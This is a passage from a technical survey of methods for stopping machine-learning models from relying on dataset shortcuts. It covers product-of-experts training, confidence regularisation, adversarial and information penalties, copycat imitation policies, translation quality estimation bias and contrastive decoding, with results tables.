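$$\begin{aligned}
P(y\mid x_B,x_R) &\propto P(y\mid x_R)\,P(x_B\mid y,x_R)\\
&= P(y\mid x_R)\,P(x_B\mid y)\\
&\propto P(y\mid x_R)\,\frac{P(y\mid x_B)}{P(y)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use Bayes' rule, and the second uses the assumption. The deficient model estimates $P(y\mid x_B)$. Training a model of $P(y\mid x_R)$ directly is usually impossible, because it would require an input with the shortcut removed. But if the product must match the correct labels and one factor is fixed, the main model does best by supplying the other factor, even though its own input includes the shortcut.

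Clark and colleagues leave out $P(y)$. On MultiNLI this changes nothing, because the three labels are equally common. In visual question answering, they want the main model to lose its preference for common answers anyway.

### How the gradient changes

Suppose a question has two possible labels and the main model is undecided, giving each a probability of $p=0.5$. The gradient with respect to the main model's score for the true label has size $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the combined probability of that label. In ordinary training, the size is $1-p$.

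| Deficient model's probability for the true label | Combined probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No deficient model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Training effort therefore shifts to the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose the shortcut is right in nine examples out of ten, and the deficient model always gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9. In ordinary training, nine examples each push the main model towards the shortcut by 0.5 and one pushes it away by 0.5, for a net push of 4. With the product, nine examples each push towards the shortcut by 0.1 and one pushes away by 0.9. These pushes cancel, so training does not push the main model to start using the shortcut.

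The gradient falls to zero when the deficient model is certain and correct, and training is unchanged when the deficient model spreads its probability evenly. Smaller gradients slow training. He et al. trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

A test of residual fitting added a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and", and varied how often that label was correct. When it was correct in 90% of the training examples and otherwise random, the accuracy of ordinary models fell by about 20% on test data where the added labels were random. With residual fitting and a hypothesis-only deficient model, the largest drop was about 5%. But if the added label is correct in every training example, a deficient model that uses it is always right, so the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing.

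Examples can also lose their influence when the deficient model solves them legitimately. He and colleagues combined three deficient models with three main models on SNLI. The weakest main model, Decomposable Attention, compares the words of the two sentences without using their order, and ESIM is a recurrent network. All figures are accuracies (%) on the ordinary test set:

| Deficient model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable Attention |
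|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 83.9 |
| Hand-made features | 76.7 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Unordered words of both sentences | 81.2 | 84.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

Every main model loses more accuracy when the deficient model is more accurate. The words of both sentences reveal a good deal about the correct label, so a deficient model that uses them leaves almost nothing to learn for a main model that can do little more than compare words. BERT can do more than that, and it loses six points. Discarding the examples that the deficient model gets right lowers accuracy far more. With the word-based deficient model, it leaves BERT at 35.8%, close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

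### When the independence assumption fails

The shortcut may be more reliable in some examples than in others, and the rest of the input may show how reliable it is. Suppose the rest of the input shows that the shortcut is uninformative in one example. The deficient model doesn't receive that information, so it still gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9. The best combined probability is 0.5, which requires the main model to give that label 0.1. The two errors cancel in training, but at test time the main model runs alone and is biased against the shortcut.

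Clark and colleagues produced this failure by adding artificial tokens to MultiNLI. In 80% of the hypotheses, the first token indicated the correct label nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, the first token was random, and a marker at the end of the hypothesis distinguished the two cases. The deficient model received only the first token. Where this token was random, the main model gave the label that the token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%.

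Their solution is a learned mixing weight, in a method called Learned-Mixin:

$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big),\qquad g(x)=\log\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot h(x)}\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector trained with everything else. The formula for $g$ keeps it positive, so the model cannot reverse the deficient model's prediction. In the experiment, $g$ was 0.00 where the token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere, and the average probability for a random token's label returned to 34.5%.

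The next table compares accuracy (%) on test data with random tokens. In the first test, the token indicates the correct label 80% of the time. In the second, it indicates the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one wrong label. The third is the test with the marker. Reweighting uses the same weights as the low-capacity detector, $1-b_y$ for an example with correct label $y$.

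| Training | Token indicates the label | Token rules out a label | Token's reliability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixing weight | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Random tokens in training too | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting does poorly in the second test because the deficient model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, which makes the weights nearly equal. The product still works there because it uses the deficient model's probabilities for all the labels.

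The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set the learned weight $g$ to zero, which switches the deficient model off. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with added sentences that resemble the question but do not answer it. The deficient model scored each sentence by the words it shares with the question. The average $g$ was 0.13, and the score on the misleading passages stayed at about 42. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of $\operatorname{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which rewards a confident contribution from the deficient model. The average $g$ rose to 5.16 and the score on the misleading passages rose to 51.8, but the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

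A large $g$ may be harmless when the deficient model is very unsure, as it was here. But if the deficient model gives a label a probability of 0.9, $g=5$ raises that to more than 0.9999. If the label is right only nine times in ten, the main model has to favour other labels strongly to correct the overconfidence. This may be why Learned-Mixin did so badly on digits with their usual colours in the comparison with ReBias.

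### RUBi's mask

In visual question answering, *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the main model's scores, instead of its probabilities, by a mask before the softmax. To make the mask, a question-only network produces one number for each answer, and a sigmoid maps each number to between 0 and 1.

They illustrate the effect with the question of what colour a banana is. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If it is green, the mask favours the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

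Both networks train together and share a question encoder. The question-only network also has its own loss, which improves its predictions. Cadene and colleagues stop the gradient of this loss before it reaches the encoder, because the gradient would otherwise train the encoder to capture the shortcut.

On VQA-CP v2, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 47.1%. Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7%, while accuracy on questions with other non-numerical answers stayed at 43.2%. A much simpler method, sampling the training questions so that all answers to a question type were equally common, reached 42.1%.

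Cadene and colleagues also checked whether their models attended to the image regions that people consider relevant. The correlation with human attention rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for their architecture and from 0.191 to 0.210 for SAN, but fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn. These changes are too small to show that the higher accuracy comes from better use of the image.

### End-to-end losses and several shortcuts

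Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the product of experts end to end, with both models learning at once, and proposed a second loss, the *debiased focal loss*:

$$\mathcal L=-(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\gamma$ is normally 2. The deficient model now affects only the weight of each example. With $\gamma=1$, the loss is the same as reweighting.

Too large a $\gamma$ can overcorrect for the shortcut. In the earlier example, the shortcut is right nine times in ten and the deficient model gives its label a probability of 0.9. With $\gamma=1$, the nine examples that fit the shortcut have a combined weight of 0.9, and so does the one exception, so the shortcut carries no information in the weighted data. With $\gamma=2$, the weights are 0.09 and 0.81, so the shortcut is wrong on nine tenths of the weighted data. The main model could then lower its loss by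 learning the reverse of the shortcut.

Training the recurrent model InferSent with this loss and a hypothesis-only deficient model raised its accuracy on SNLI-hard from 68.9% to 73.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the whole SNLI test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. The gap between the two closed mainly because the model got worse on easy examples. BERT gained 2.5 points on SNLI-hard and lost only one point on the whole test set.

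Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also multiplied in the predictions of several deficient models at once. BERT trained against a hypothesis-only model improved on the hard part of MultiNLI but scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% from ordinary training. It reached 66.3% on HANS when trained against a deficient model based on word overlap and sentence structure. When trained against both, it reached 68.0% on HANS and kept most of the gain on the hard part of MultiNLI.

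Removing only one shortcut may make a model rely more on the others. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on photographs in which the background, a watermark or both gave away the label. Classifiers trained with both cues did better on misleading test images than those trained with the background cue alone, apparently because the watermark made them rely less on the background. The researchers infer that removing a weak shortcut could push a model back to a stronger one, although this experiment compared training sets and did not remove any shortcut during training.

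*MAVias* (2024), by Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, aims to handle many shortcuts in image classification without anyone naming them in advance. It describes each training image with tags such as "dog", "couch" and "pillow", and a language model selects the tags that are irrelevant to the class. A small network turns these tags into scores for each class, and training adds them to the main model's scores, as in a product of experts. An extra loss term limits the size of the main model's scores relative to the tags' scores, so that neither set dominates. On ImageNet-9, where the shortcuts are not labelled, Sarridis and colleagues report gains of 5 to 10% in accuracy over competing methods. The method relies on the language model's judgement of what is irrelevant.

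### Confidence regularisation

A product of experts often lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced most of this loss to examples the shortcut solves, which have too little influence on training. Adding the deficient model's predictions back at test time restored accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered the score on HANS again.

Their alternative, *confidence regularisation*, keeps every example and changes the answer that the main model should give. It has three steps:

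1. Train a "teacher" with the same architecture as the main model in the ordinary way, and record its probabilities $t_k$ for each example.
2. Let $\beta$ be the deficient model's probability for the correct label, and flatten the teacher's answer accordingly:

$$t'_k=\frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

3. Train the main model to reproduce $t'$ instead of the label.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the other two. If $\beta=0.1$, the main model's target for the correct label is 0.87. If $\beta=0.9$, the target is 0.40, with 0.30 for each of the others. The correct label still has the highest probability, so the main model can still learn from the example, but it learns not to be confident when the shortcut alone gives the answer. The method has no penalty weight to tune, which helps because most shifted test sets have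 no development data.

On HANS, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as with a product of experts, and accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. Some of the gain did not come from the deficient model, because training on the teacher's unflattened answers raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

The method is weaker when the shortcut solves most of the training data. Quora Question Pairs asks whether two questions mean the same, and word overlap alone solves almost 80% of its training examples. The targets there are mostly close to uniform, so they carry little information. The shifted test set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words and often different meanings:

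| Training | Quora, same meaning | Quora, different | PAWS, same meaning | PAWS, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularisation loses less accuracy on pairs with the same meaning, but it removes much less of the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data, their method reached 77.1% overall accuracy on PAWS, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training.

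### Masking shortcut words

Li and colleagues' method, DBR, uses its deficient model to decide which examples to alter. This model receives only the three words that contribute most to the correct label. Li and colleagues measure its confidence by the variance of its probabilities across the labels. They rescale this variance within each batch, from 0 for the least confident prediction to 1 for the most confident, and mask the three words with that probability.

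The main model then processes both the original and the masked text. If $p$ and $p'$ are its two predictions and $m$ is their average, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\text{CE}(p,y)+\lambda\left[\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,m)\right].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bracketed term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when masking does not change the prediction. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.5 for MultiNLI and Quora, and 3 for FEVER.

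Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6% and on the hard part of MultiNLI from 77.0% to 78.8%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 84.5%. Always masking the three words gave a smaller gain on HANS (to 67.4%) and lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.9%. Another method in Li and colleagues' results reached 68.7% on HANS, although they state that DBR outperforms every other method on that test.

The idea is risky because the three words often include a negation, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence, yet the penalty discourages the main model from changing its answer when the negation disappears. Random masking reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

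### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data

The table lists accuracy (%) before and after applying each method. The first eight rows are for BERT, trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS. In the other rows, the shifted test set is VQA-CP v2, and the ordinary data, where available, are from VQA v2.

| Method | Source | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
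| Learned mixing weight | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
| Product of experts, end to end | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| RUBi's mask | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.5 | 61.9 → 61.8 |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 83.0 | 61.1 → 69.2 |
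| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | 84.6 → 84.7 | 61.1 → 69.1 |
| DBR | Li and colleagues | 84.5 → 84.5 | 62.4 → 68.6 |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | – | 39.2 → 39.9 |
| Learned mixing weight | Clark and colleagues | – | 39.2 → 48.7 |
| Learned weight, entropy penalty | Clark and colleagues | – | 39.2 → 52.1 |
| RUBi's mask | Cadene and colleagues | 63.1 → 61.2 | 38.5 → 47.1 |

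Residual fitting is missing because He and colleagues report HANS results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each label. When the deficient model used hand-made features, BERT's F1 on non-entailed pairs rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for word overlap and from 0.4 to 41.2 for unbroken stretches of the premise. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

The differences between the best HANS scores mean little, because the product of experts' score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points between training runs in the experiments of Utama and colleagues. The methods differ more clearly in how much performance they lose on ordinary data, where confidence regularisation and DBR do best.

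The ranking also depends on the task. The learned weight gains only 1.6 points on HANS but 9.5 on VQA-CP, where the plain product gains less than one. A likely reason is that the question's type predicts the answer well for some questions and badly for others. Clark and colleagues found that $g$ followed this difference, and its rank correlation with the deficient model's expected accuracy was 0.77.

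### What remains in the representation

A product of experts changes how strongly each example influences training but, unlike an adversary or a dependence penalty, doesn't directly constrain the representation. Once the updates towards and away from the shortcut cancel, nothing removes the shortcut from the representation. For example, BERT can already encode which words two sentences share before it is trained on natural language inference. The final classifier may stop relying on that information while the encoder keeps it.

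He and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a negation is part of a sentence's meaning. In their view, the problem is the word's link to the label, not the word itself. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues likewise object that an adversary can remove features that inference requires.

They also measured how strongly the main model's loss on each example correlated with the deficient model's. The correlation fell with both of their training losses, so the two models' errors had become less alike. This is evidence only about the model's answers. Testing whether the encoder still contains the shortcut requires training a probe on its frozen representations. If the shortcut is still there, fine-tuning the model on data with the same flaw could quickly restore the old behaviour.

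## Keeping useful language knowledge while removing copied answers

A hypothesis-only model learns some grammar and word meaning along with the words that give away the answer. The main model needs grammar and word meaning to compare the hypothesis with the premise, so penalizing everything the two models share also discourages useful knowledge. For example, Grand and Belinkov's adversary made a visual question answering model ignore linguistic cues. The same problem arises when the deficient model predicts human answers, because that also requires understanding the question.

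### How much a correct model shares with the shortcut

A small example shows how much a penalty can take away. Let $Y$ be a balanced yes-or-no label and $B$ a shortcut that matches it 90% of the time, with mismatches equally common for both labels. Let $M$ be the main model's answer, and write

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$. Here $h(0.1)\approx 0.47$ bits.

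If the main model is always right, then $M=Y$, and it shares with the shortcut

$$I(Y;B)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid B)=1-h(0.1)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

If the model copies the shortcut, $M=B$ and it shares $H(B)=1$ bit with $B$. Plain mutual information therefore penalises the copier more, but it also penalises a model that doesn't copy the shortcut.

A strong enough penalty forces $M$ to be independent of $B$. Since $B$ is balanced, an independent answer differs from it on exactly half of the examples. Wherever $M$ differs from $B$, either $M$ is wrong or the shortcut is, so

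$$0.5=P(M\neq B)\;\le\;P(M\neq Y)+P(Y\neq B)=P(M\neq Y)+0.1.$$

The model's training accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The model reaches that limit by answering correctly on every exception to the shortcut and on five ninths of the other examples. The limit falls as the shortcut gets stronger, to 51% for a shortcut that matches the label 99% of the time.

Conditioning mutual information on the label changes the results. A model that is always right gives the same answer for every example with a given label, so its conditional mutual information with the shortcut is zero. For a model that copies the shortcut, it is still $H(B\mid Y)=h(0.1)\approx 0.47$ bits.

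| Main model | Training accuracy | $I(M;B)$ | $I(M;B\mid Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Copies the shortcut | 90% | 1 | 0.47 |
| Best model independent of the shortcut | 60% | 0 | 0.08 |

The independent model's 0.08 bits arise because it is wrong only where the shortcut is right. Once the label is known, its answer therefore depends on the shortcut, which gives $h(0.6)-0.9\,h(5/9)\approx 0.08$ bits.

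Vasudeva and colleagues penalise dependence conditional on the label, whereas ReBias does not condition on the label. Bahng and colleagues note that earlier work on fairness used both conditional and unconditional independence.

### Necessary and sufficient features

A perfect model could do without the shortcut in this example, but it would need many of the shortcuts found in language. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the name of a film director in a review with a negation in natural language inference. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name does not change whether the review is positive, but removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a model has to notice the word to find the label.

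They formalised the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $Y(X_i=x_i)$ be the label that an example would have if someone set its feature $X_i$ to the value $x_i$. Averaged over contexts, the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are

$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \,\big|\, X_i=x_i,\;Y=y\big),$$

$$\text{PS}=P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \,\big|\, X_i\neq x_i,\;Y\neq y\big).$$

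A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. The director's name is neither. A negation is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient, since many negated sentences are true. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious unless it is fully sufficient. They admit that this definition covers almost every feature in language, because context can modify nearly anything.

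Entailment also usually depends on word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing a shared word with a random one, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", usually removes the entailment. Researchers built the HANS dataset because shared words alone don't guarantee entailment.

This makes it harder to say what a debiased model should do. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two common ideas of a spurious correlation. Under the first, any correlation between a single word and the label is suspect, so no word should predict the label on its own. Under the second, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation, and a model's answer should not change when the spurious feature does. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither requirement suits negation, because the correct label depends on it.

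They tested what happens when training removes each type of feature from a representation. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to a quarter of the hypotheses in MultiNLI, 90% of them in neutral examples. The necessary feature was word overlap. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on subsamples in which feature and label were independent. They then applied iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats.

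Removing the punctuation feature hardly affected task accuracy. A linear classifier could still detect word overlap until about 300 rounds of projection, and when the classifier's accuracy fell, task accuracy fell sharply too. The comparison with punctuation is important because hundreds of projections might damage any representation. Joshi and colleagues measured task accuracy on the group that suffered most, such as pairs with high overlap and no entailment, so the average loss across all groups is smaller.

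Necessary features are also harder to test. To find out whether a model relies on a director's name, a tester can change the name and see whether the answer changes. Changing a negation should change the answer, so the tester has to keep the negation and alter its context, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. BERT scored 12.9% on the pairs from HANS and 82.5% on those from MultiNLI's development data, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS contains passives and adverbs such as "probably" that are rare in MultiNLI, so some failures on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

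### Which layer to penalise

Conditioning on the label protects a correct model only if the penalty applies to its answers. A penalty on internal representations could still harm a correct model, because it may need to encode the shortcut to do the task.

Suppose every hypothesis either states or denies that a dog is running, and every premise either confirms it or rules it out. Let $N$ be true when the hypothesis contains a negation, and let $A$ be true when the premise confirms that the dog is running. The pair is a contradiction when $N$ and $A$ are both true or both false. Suppose also that crowd workers negated 90% of the contradictions and 10% of the other hypotheses, so $N$ is a shortcut of the strength used above.

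A network that solves this task properly has to encode both $N$ and $A$ at some layer $z$ before it combines them. At that layer,

$$I(z;N\mid Y)=H(N\mid Y)-H(N\mid z,Y)=0.47-0=0.47\text{ bits},$$

which is exactly what a copier shares. At the output, the correct model shares nothing and the copier still shares 0.47 bits. A penalty on the output can therefore tell the two models apart, whereas a penalty on $z$ cannot.

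Removing the negation $N$ from this layer would reduce the correct model's accuracy to 50%. In these data, the premise confirms the running dog in 90% of both the contradictions and the other pairs, so $A$ alone carries no information about the label.

The argument also explains why researchers penalise hidden layers. The output is computed from $z$, so it cannot share more information with the shortcut than $z$ does. Removing the shortcut from $z$ therefore also removes it from the output, whereas a shortcut removed only from the output may remain in $z$.

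An experiment by Joshi and colleagues on artificial data suggests that networks keep necessary features. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols. In one version, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical. In the other, a "2" anywhere in the sequence reversed the label. After training recurrent networks, they tried to detect the "2" from the last layer with a linear classifier. When the "2" was irrelevant to the task, it became harder to detect as its correlation with the label weakened, but when it was necessary, it stayed easy to detect even with no correlation. This evidence is indirect because the experiment involved no penalty, but it implies that a penalty on that layer would work against a feature the task requires.

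By this argument, the question-only adversary is riskiest because it acts on the question encoding, where the question's meaning is most needed. ReBias is safer because the network can combine the negation with the premise before the layer that ReBias normally penalises. The method of Vasudeva and colleagues is safest, since it compares only the answers.

### Policies that copy the previous action

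Imitation learning shows why it is useful to condition on the label when the shortcut and the correct answer are nearly the same. In imitation learning, a network called a policy learns to choose the action that an expert chose in the same situation. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied what goes wrong when the policy sees recent observations as well as the current one.

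One example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action will match the demonstration at every step except the one where the expert stops braking. When the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it will never stop braking.

Several earlier studies found that policies given a longer history performed worse in use, even though earlier observations should help, since a single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving. The same policies predicted held-out demonstrations better, because those demonstrations contain the same shortcut.

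Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but not velocities. They trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. For the one-legged Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the imitator's. The imitator was more predictable than the expert on all six robots. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

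One remedy is to train an adversary to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the policy's internal encoding $e_t$, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. This adversary predicts the shortcut, unlike the question-only adversary, which predicts the label. But consecutive actions are so similar that an encoding with no information about the previous action would contain little about the next one.

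Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the correct next action $a_t$ as an extra input. With encoder $E$, action predictor $F$ and adversary $D$, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathcal L\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal L\big(D(e_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)+\lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The adversary can already infer something about the previous action from $a_t$, so the encoder only has to remove what the encoding reveals beyond that. The adversarial term therefore approximates a penalty on the conditional mutual information $I(e_t;a_{t-1}\mid a_t)$. The last term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a distribution instead of a fixed vector, and this term penalises all the information that the distribution transmits, whether or not it concerns the previous action.

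The table gives the average reward over five training runs. Higher is better, including for Reacher, where all rewards are negative.

| Training | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1,300 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 | −38 |
| Two observations | 1,750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| + bottleneck | 2,030 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 | 1,260 |
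| + bottleneck, plain adversary | 1,629 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1,310 | 795 |
| + conditioned adversary | 1,970 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 | 1,260 |
| + bottleneck, conditioned adversary | 2,150 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,780 | 4,963 | −10 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

Adding the plain adversary to the bottleneck lowered the reward on four of the six robots, while adding the conditioned adversary raised it on five and barely changed it on the sixth. This is good evidence for conditioning, although the differences on Walker2d are well within the variation between runs.

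Wen and colleagues call the conditioned adversary the most important component. The table supports this less clearly, because the bottleneck alone did about as well on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A general penalty on information apparently removes much of the copying, even though it doesn't specifically target the previous action.

On Hopper, after training with the conditioned adversary, a new network that received the encoding and the next action predicted the previous action with an error of 0.0060, no better than the 0.0050 from the next action alone. With an encoding from ordinary training, the error was 0.0004. The adversary therefore left no information about the previous action that this network could find, beyond what the next action already provided.

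Adversarial training also raised the error in predicting the expert's next action, from 0.0009 with ordinary training to 0.0095 with the conditioned adversary and 0.0146 with the plain one. Part of this rise is harmless, because the ordinary policy achieved its low error by copying. But the penalty acts on an intermediate encoding, and the previous action is a clue to the robot's velocity, so the penalty may have removed some useful information too.

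More data can work better than any of these penalties. DAGGER, which queries the expert for actions in the situations the learner gets into, reached 2,170 on Walker2d with 1,000 queries. Wen and colleagues reported that their method did not yet significantly improve policies that learned from images.

### Fluency as part of translation quality

In translation quality estimation, a model scores a machine translation without a reference translation. The model should read both the source sentence and the translation. A model that reads only the translation can learn to assess fluency, which is part of quality, but a fluent translation can still have the wrong meaning.

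Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that the shortcut was partly in the labels. One of them, a native German speaker, read 1,000 English-German test translations and marked 145 as fluent but unfaithful to the source. The annotation guidelines required such translations to score below 70 out of 100, but the annotators had scored more than half of them higher.

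The researchers compared four remedies on the two language pairs where the problem was worst:

- **Second language pair:** the model also learns to score Romanian–English translations, which require both sentences.
- **Mismatched pairs:** the model also learns to tell real sentence pairs from shuffled ones.
- **Adversary:** gradient reversal penalises the shared network for predicting the score from the translation alone.
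- **Focal loss:** a separate translation-only model reduces the weight of examples that it scores accurately.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and human scores, first with both sentences and then with the translation alone.

| Training | English–German, both | English–German, translation only | English–Chinese, both | English–Chinese, translation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
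| Second language pair | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mismatched pairs | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Adversary | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Focal loss | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The ordinary English–German model predicted the scores slightly better without the source sentence. The adversary removed the dependence on the translation but almost halved the accuracy of the full model. Focal loss changed little. Mismatched pairs gave the best balance. They greatly reduced the translation-only correlation, with little or no loss when the model read both sentences.

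Behnke and colleagues attribute the adversary's failure to the useful information in the translation. They argue that nobody can solve inference or visual question answering from the partial input, whereas a translation alone reveals spelling and grammar. The difference is one of degree, since a question also narrows down its possible answers.

The mismatched pairs avoid this problem because they penalise nothing. The model can't recognise a shuffled pair from the translation alone, so the extra task rewards it for comparing the two sentences and still lets it judge fluency. When Behnke and colleagues tested the English–German model on Romanian–English translations, which it had not been trained on, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.56.

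However, a low translation-only correlation is not a good target in itself, because even a model that judged quality perfectly would give some credit for fluency. The test also withholds the source sentence from a model trained with one, so a low correlation may mean only that the model now rates every translation without a source as a mismatch.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, developed a similar approach. They added noise to accurate translations and trained the model to distinguish the clean pairs from the noisy ones. They report much better quality estimates and less bias.

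### Separating the parts of a question

Another way to keep useful language knowledge is to decide in advance what each part of the input may influence. Agrawal and colleagues built a model for visual question answering that separates recognising visual concepts from predicting which answers are possible. It clearly outperformed the Stacked Attention Network on both versions of VQA-CP.

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors in VQA via Decomposed Linguistic Representations*, divided the question encoding itself into three parts:

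1. The *type* representation identifies the type of question and the set of possible answers, such as yes and no, colours or numbers.
2. The *object* representation directs attention to the relevant region of the image.
3. The *concept* representation is compared with that region to find the answer.

For "Is the bus red?", the question type limits the answer to yes or no, the object is the bus, and the concept to check is red. For "What color is the bus?", the question type supplies a list of colours, and the model checks each against the bus. The model can therefore use the question to rule out "beach" as a colour, but it should use the image to choose between red and blue.

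This design preserves the knowledge that a plain adversary tends to destroy, and Jing and colleagues report that it is effective on VQA-CP. It requires a designer who knows how questions are built. The shortcut also remains possible, because the step that compares concepts with the image learns from the flawed data too and could still come to favour common answers.

### Contrastive decoding

Nearly every word a language model writes depends on grammar, so a method that subtracts a weaker model's predictions has to account for the models' shared knowledge at every step. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used two already trained models of different sizes, with no further training. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so the method chooses words to which the large model gives a much higher probability than the small one does.

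The method is closely related to a product of experts, in which the main model learns the ratio of the combined prediction to the deficient model's. Contrastive decoding computes such a ratio directly. For each candidate token $x$ (a word or part of a word), the score is

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}\log p_{\text{large}}(x)-\log p_{\text{small}}(x) & \text{if } p_{\text{large}}(x)\ge\alpha\,\max_w p_{\text{large}}(w),\\[2pt] -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

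where both probabilities depend on the text so far and $\alpha=0.1$. A search procedure then looks for the continuation with the highest total score.

The condition is there because small models also know grammar and some common sense, and subtraction alone would penalise this knowledge. Li and colleagues describe two ways in which it fails:

- **A correct token loses.** The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference in log-probability is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher.
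- **An absurd token wins.** In a passage about Hawaii, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ and the small model gave it $8\times10^{-14}$. Both consider it nearly impossible, but the difference of 10.6 was the highest of any token.

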